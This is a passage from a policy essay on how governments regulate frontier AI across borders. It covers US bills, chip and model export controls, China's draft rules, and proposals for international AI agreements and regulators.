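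Congress has begun to write its own rules. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after a first discussion draft. By December 4 there were three major proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

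| Proposal | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

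None of them is law, but any of them would give Americans more control over the next decision to block a model, because elected politicians would have debated the grounds for it in public. People in other countries could better predict such decisions, which matters a lot to a hospital that has to plan, but they would still have no vote on them.

### Controls on chips

Before the Anthropic order, American export controls had dealt with hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing to most of the world and divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and a third group, including China and Russia, would have been shut out. The Trump administration withdrew the rule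 and promised a replacement. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, listed possibilities ranging from stricter global licensing without tiers to controls aimed at smuggling routes in Southeast Asia.

The United States then loosened its policy toward China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The next month the Commerce Department began to review such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. It kept its restrictions on Nvidia's best chips. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that the department had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The government cut off Canadians' access to a consumer product in the same year that it allowed some chip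 sales to China, so it is hard to see a single strategy behind American export controls.

China has chokepoints too. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in chipmaking equipment and many other machines. A few weeks later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce in which the United States also suspended a broad extension of its blacklist. The United States and China each have a reason for restraint because the other can cut off its supplies in return, a threat Kenya cannot make against either of them.

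Cutting off chips also takes effect more slowly than cutting off a model. A country that can no longer buy chips can keep using the ones in its data centers for years, which gives its government time to find other suppliers or negotiate. Users of a hosted model lose access as soon as the developer complies, which for Fable 5 was less than five hours after the letter arrived.

### China's proposal of October 2026

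On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

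China's draft is almost the opposite of the American order. Lutnick's letter stopped people from using a model that never left its servers, while the draft would control the transfer of models abroad but not their use online. A company in Nairobi could keep using a Chinese chatbot over the internet, but a Chinese developer would need a license to install a restricted model in a Nairobi data center.

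For now, that is more generous to foreign users, but the exemption favors the form of trade that leaves them most dependent. A chatbot that runs in China would stay under Chinese law, and the government could later order its developer to cut off foreigners, as the American government did. China would find it harder to withdraw a model installed in Nairobi, which would also be within reach of Kenyan courts. Much depends on which models officials restrict and how much they simplify the licensing.

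China is also a useful comparison for the trilemma because its citizens cannot vote the government out. To control AI exports, a home state evidently needs legal authority over important suppliers and the will to use it, but it does not need to be a democracy. The public can see more of the Chinese draft than of the American framework, though publishing a rule does not in itself give people a say in it.

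### Chinese models in American companies

A cutoff does less harm if customers can switch suppliers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, but it cites reports that the best of them can already do most of what Fable 5 does. American export controls can't restrict the supply of those models. Singapore has built its national model program on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. If governments respond to the June order by turning to Chinese models too, the United States will have less power over them the next time it cuts off access.

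American companies are also switching to Chinese open-weight models. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that both startups and large firms are adopting them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), from the news site The Record, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as the chairs' examples. The chairs call the trend a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Price explains this adoption better than fear of a cutoff, since American companies have less reason than foreign ones to worry about US export controls.

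The United States is therefore a host state too. It has the most capable models, but some of its companies build products on models whose training Americans had no influence over. Its position is still much better than Kenya's, because those companies could switch to American models, though at a higher price.

Neither government can recall or switch off a model that a company has already downloaded. China's draft exempts what developers have already published, so China's main leverage would be to block the export of later versions. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

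That leaves rules for the people who use the models. The American government can refuse to buy products built on Chinese models, as the House chairs propose, and contractors would probably comply because they want the business. A general ban would be harder. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Even if a ban survived in court, officials would have to find out which model a company was running on its own computers, and a company that had adapted and renamed a Chinese model could be hard to catch.

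## The record of international AI agreements

Neither the United States nor China needed other governments' consent to control its AI exports. Governments have also negotiated AI agreements, but have given up very little authority in them. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) reports that international organizations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, more than the 154 from national authorities. The best-known international ones, such as the OECD's 2019 principles, are not binding. The table compares five more recent efforts.

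| Instrument | Members | Legal force | Enforcement | Who speaks for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 21 signatories, one ratification | Binding once in force | Countries report to each other; no fines | Governments, and parliaments that vote on ratification |
| UN scientific panel (2025) | 40 experts | None | None | Nobody directly; experts serve in a personal capacity |
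| UN Global Dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | None | None | Governments, with companies and civil society taking part |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | China and 28 other countries | No known binding AI rules | None known | Governments |
| Paris Call (2026) | Six countries and ten companies | None | None | Governments and the companies themselves |

### The Council of Europe convention

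The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened a treaty for signature in Vilnius that is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty will be the first legally binding international treaty on AI when it enters into force.

The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. China and India have not signed. Only the EU has ratified it, on May 15, 2026, twenty months after the signing ceremony. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and according to the Council of Europe, at least three must come from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications are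 needed, including three from member states. Even if four states had ratified in early December 2026, the convention would not have applied until April 2027.

The convention imposes broad duties. Each country must "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency, accountability and the protection of elections, in a way that suits its own legal system. A country that already has suitable laws may not have to change anything. The EU, for example, declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act.

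The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a government has to address the risks but can choose how. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to these companies, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures."

The convention's exemptions matter more for the gravest risks. It does not cover national defense, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a developer trains an open-weight model that could help someone make a pathogen, most of the work is therefore exempt until the model is released, after which nobody can recall it.

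The convention is more democratic than the other four efforts. Civil society groups took part in the negotiations as observers, and elected parliaments can vote on the result. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. But the convention avoids the trilemma mainly because it requires so little. It doesn't open markets, and it removes few choices that national parliaments still had under their existing human rights commitments.

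### Three places to meet

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. The panel's 40 members write an annual report on evidence about non-military AI but may not prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel could still be useful where a home state would gain from a safeguard but underestimates the danger, though it could do little where the state understands the danger and prefers to let foreigners bear it.

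China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes its purpose as addressing AI governance from the perspective of the Global South, which suggests a forum more than a regulator. Görgen, who has advised Brazil's industry ministry, contrasts it with American plans made "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote." Poorer countries get seats in the new organization, but nothing so far indicates that they get influence over Chinese developers.

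In June, France invited the heads of several AI developers to the G7 summit, where OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to Newsday (2026). The G7 already had a voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers report on their safety practices. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the leaders' texts did not mention it.

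The Paris Call followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Government.nl published the text as a "diplomatic statement" titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, the signatories accept that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they promise shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth.

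The promise of alerts may be the most useful, because a company that hears about an attack on a competitor's model can check its own. The promise to test commits a developer to very little if the developer decides what testing is appropriate.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a much larger request, asking countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Guterres's one-year deadline is long enough for a declaration but probably too short to bring a treaty into force, judging by the Council of Europe's experience with a much less demanding text.

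Some cooperation happens without agreements. J.P. Singh's team compared the national AI strategies that more than 70 countries have published since 2016. In *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026), Singh reports that EU countries' strategies resemble each other, that Latin American countries' strategies do too, and that Spain's has much in common with both groups. The American and Chinese strategies resemble no other country's. Singh concludes that something like global cooperation is already under way. But the method compares the words in documents, so it can't show whether governments regulate alike. The similarities also exclude the United States and China, which are home to nearly all the frontier developers.

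### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agreement, modeled on aviation regulation, that would have real consequences for countries outside it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises flying and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground a plane, but American regulators can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have similar policies.

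A new International AI Organization would do the same for AI. If South Korea joined, it would first pass a law requiring licenses for very large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and big data centers. The organization would certify the country if it found that the law met the common standard and that Korean regulators could enforce it. South Korea would in turn ban products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries its memory chips.

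Korean officials would inspect Korean developers, which would help keep trade secrets from foreigners. A state too small to run its own agency could ask the organization to inspect companies for it.

Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring countries to apply the trade restrictions in order to be certified. Governments usually hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because they would lose trade and each would rather leave it to the others. Under this rule, South Korea would risk losing its own certificate if it kept buying from an uncertified country.

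Members would keep their own laws, and AI safety rules would not restrict trade between them. Their voters could choose rules stricter than the standard, but a country that chose weaker ones would lose its market access. The design therefore gives up some democratic choice among members and a lot of integration with non-members. It resembles the golden straitjacket, except that governments would negotiate the limits on voters' choices, and the limits would prevent rules from being too weak.

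As evidence that such systems work, Trager and colleagues report 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this improvement. Trager and colleagues also report that 76 percent of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. The compliance figures are better evidence that the threat of a bad rating changes laws, but they don't measure how much money laundering those laws prevented.

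The aviation system works largely because the United States enforces it. If the United States stayed out of the AI version, a member such as South Korea would have to ban GPT, Claude and Gemini, along with any car whose braking software an engineer had written with their help. Few governments would do that, so the threat would not persuade the United States to join. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version could collapse if a few key markets left, and that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. A group of countries could start with AI in cars and medical devices, which inspectors already check before sale, but this would leave out the most dangerous models.

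### Licensing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubt that governments will ever agree on detailed AI rules. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they point to medical devices, where an effort to harmonize regulation began in 1992 and failed after twenty years. They want each government to decide what results it requires and license private companies to achieve them.

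A government might require, for example, that hiring software not put women at an unjustified disadvantage. Private regulators would apply for a license by showing that their methods achieve this. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one and switch later. The government would audit the results and could revoke the license of a regulator that was too lenient with the developers that hired it.

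Hadfield and Clark give an example of how this would work across borders. Seven private regulators check facial recognition for unequal treatment. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of people, like juries. Canada licenses all seven. Japan rejects the jury-based regulator, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the three that audit data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, although each country may set its own target for fairness. A company that hires the jury-based regulator has to stay out of Japan or pay for a second regulator.

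The three governments do not have to agree on what fairness means, and neither would the United States and China. In terms of the trilemma, this is a less demanding version of the Bretton Woods compromise. Each country's voters keep control over its goals, and the market stays divided wherever governments accept different regulators. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a company might lobby Japan to accept the juries. Japan would keep its formal sovereignty, but a smaller country that needed the product might not feel free to refuse.

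The design suits hiring tools better than frontier models because there are few frontier developers. If five developers of equal size were divided as evenly as possible among three regulators, each regulator would lose at least half its revenue if it lost one customer. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before 2008 because the banks that sold mortgage bonds paid for the ratings. Hadfield and Clark recognize that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market, and that regulators might help their customers cheat.

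Hadfield and Clark's main remedy is government audits, but some results are hard to audit. A government can compare regulators by counting the self-driving car accidents among each one's customers, but it can't compare them by counting biological attacks, because it has to prevent those attacks. Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe from such misuse. Those experts would need much of the technical knowledge that governments hired private regulators to supply.

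National licensing also does nothing for people outside the country that grants the license. If that country licenses a careless regulator, an attacker can use the resulting model anywhere. The version proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) might leave foreigners worse off. It would make oversight by private bodies voluntary and protect developers that accept it from lawsuits over customers' misuse. If American law included that protection, a Kenyan hospital attacked by a criminal using an American model could lose its best chance of compensation.

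### A supranational agency

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes furthest. It argues for an international regulator that can make binding law, settle disputes and enforce its decisions, because national AI policies affect other countries. States would create the agency by treaty and vote on its rules, and a state that lost the vote would still have to comply. Inspectors could visit a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and a court could fine the developer.

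This design is global federalism for one industry, like the EU's AI Act but for the whole world. It keeps integration and could keep democracy if voters had some control over the agency, but states would give up their independence in the areas the agency covered. Of the three designs, only this one could overrule a home state that refused to require a safeguard.

Politicians and executives more often mention the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is much weaker. It refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Trager and colleagues note that its inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An exact copy for AI would inspect countries such as Kenya but exempt the United States and China, which build the most capable models. Altman's version, as Görgen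 describes it, is a forum led by Washington that would set global standards and make access to the technology depend on following them. Host states would then have to follow rules that the home state had largely written.

A true supranational agency would need American and Chinese consent, and neither country has an obvious reason to give it. The United States has kept the WTO's Appellate Body from hearing cases for about seven years and voted against a scientific panel that has no power over anyone. A serious accident might change the American position, as the failure of Herstatt Bank changed the views of bank supervisors, but the standards that followed Herstatt were non-binding.

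International standard-setting also tends to be slow, while AI changes quickly and unpredictably, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The paper suggests working with faster expert bodies and offering members access to AI or computing power as an incentive to join. Relying on these bodies would help with the delay, but it would also leave more decisions to unelected experts.

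### Who should have a say?

Voters in any one country have little say over global rules. Danes fill about 2 percent of the seats in the European Parliament, and Denmark would have about 0.07 percent of the votes in a world body that allocated them by population. Danes could repeal a national law after an election, but they would need other countries' agreement to change a global one. Those who attend technical meetings abroad are also mostly officials and company experts. Hadfield and Clark criticize a 2021 international standards report for offering statistical measures of bias, because courts and regulators normally decide what counts as discrimination, under laws that elected politicians can change.

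Defenders of global rules reply that national decisions already affect foreigners who have no vote. Nobody in Poland or Kenya had a say in the order that cut off Fable 5. Many political philosophers hold the all-affected principle, which says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it. Taken literally, the principle goes too far, since American interest rates affect nearly everyone and few people think Kenyans should help set them.

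How badly a decision can hurt people, and whether they can avoid the harm, seems a better guide to who should have a say in it than whether they must obey it. On that basis, foreigners have a strong claim to a say over models that could help start a pandemic and a weak one over American hiring software. A narrower principle gives a say only to those who must obey a rule. Lutnick's letter gave orders to Anthropic and not to its foreign customers, so those customers would have had no claim to a say. But an American developer that has to obey the AI Act would then have a better claim to be heard in Brussels than a Polish hospital has in Washington, which seems backwards.

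The alternative to a global body is also less democratic than it may seem. Görgen points out that no legislature voted on the American system for reviewing frontier models, whereas a treaty would need the Senate's consent.

Still, giving every government a vote would not give every person an equal say. If each UN member had one vote, the 97 least populous countries would have a majority with less than 5 percent of the world's people. Weighting votes by population would give China and India together about 35 percent of the votes and the United States 4 percent. The Varieties of Democracy project, whose ratings Funke and Zhong used, estimated that 72 percent of the world's population lived under autocracies in 2024. Most votes weighted by population would therefore belong to governments that are hard or impossible for their citizens to remove.

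Tallberg and colleagues distinguish between how global rules are made and what they achieve, and ask whether each is democratic and fair. A body with a poor voting system might still earn support if it prevented serious harm. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people cared more about whether rules protected their safety than whether the rules were national or international. But good results are a weak basis for authority, because people who dislike a decision need some way to change it.

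Foreigners could also have a right to be heard without having a vote. WTO members already grant each other this right for many product rules. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government planning a rule that departs from international standards and would significantly affect trade must notify the other members and consider their comments. A similar duty for AI would let Kenya object before the United States adopted a licensing system, and it would be a small burden on the United States. It would not have stopped the order of June 12, because the agreement lets governments skip the comment period when they face an urgent threat to safety or national security.
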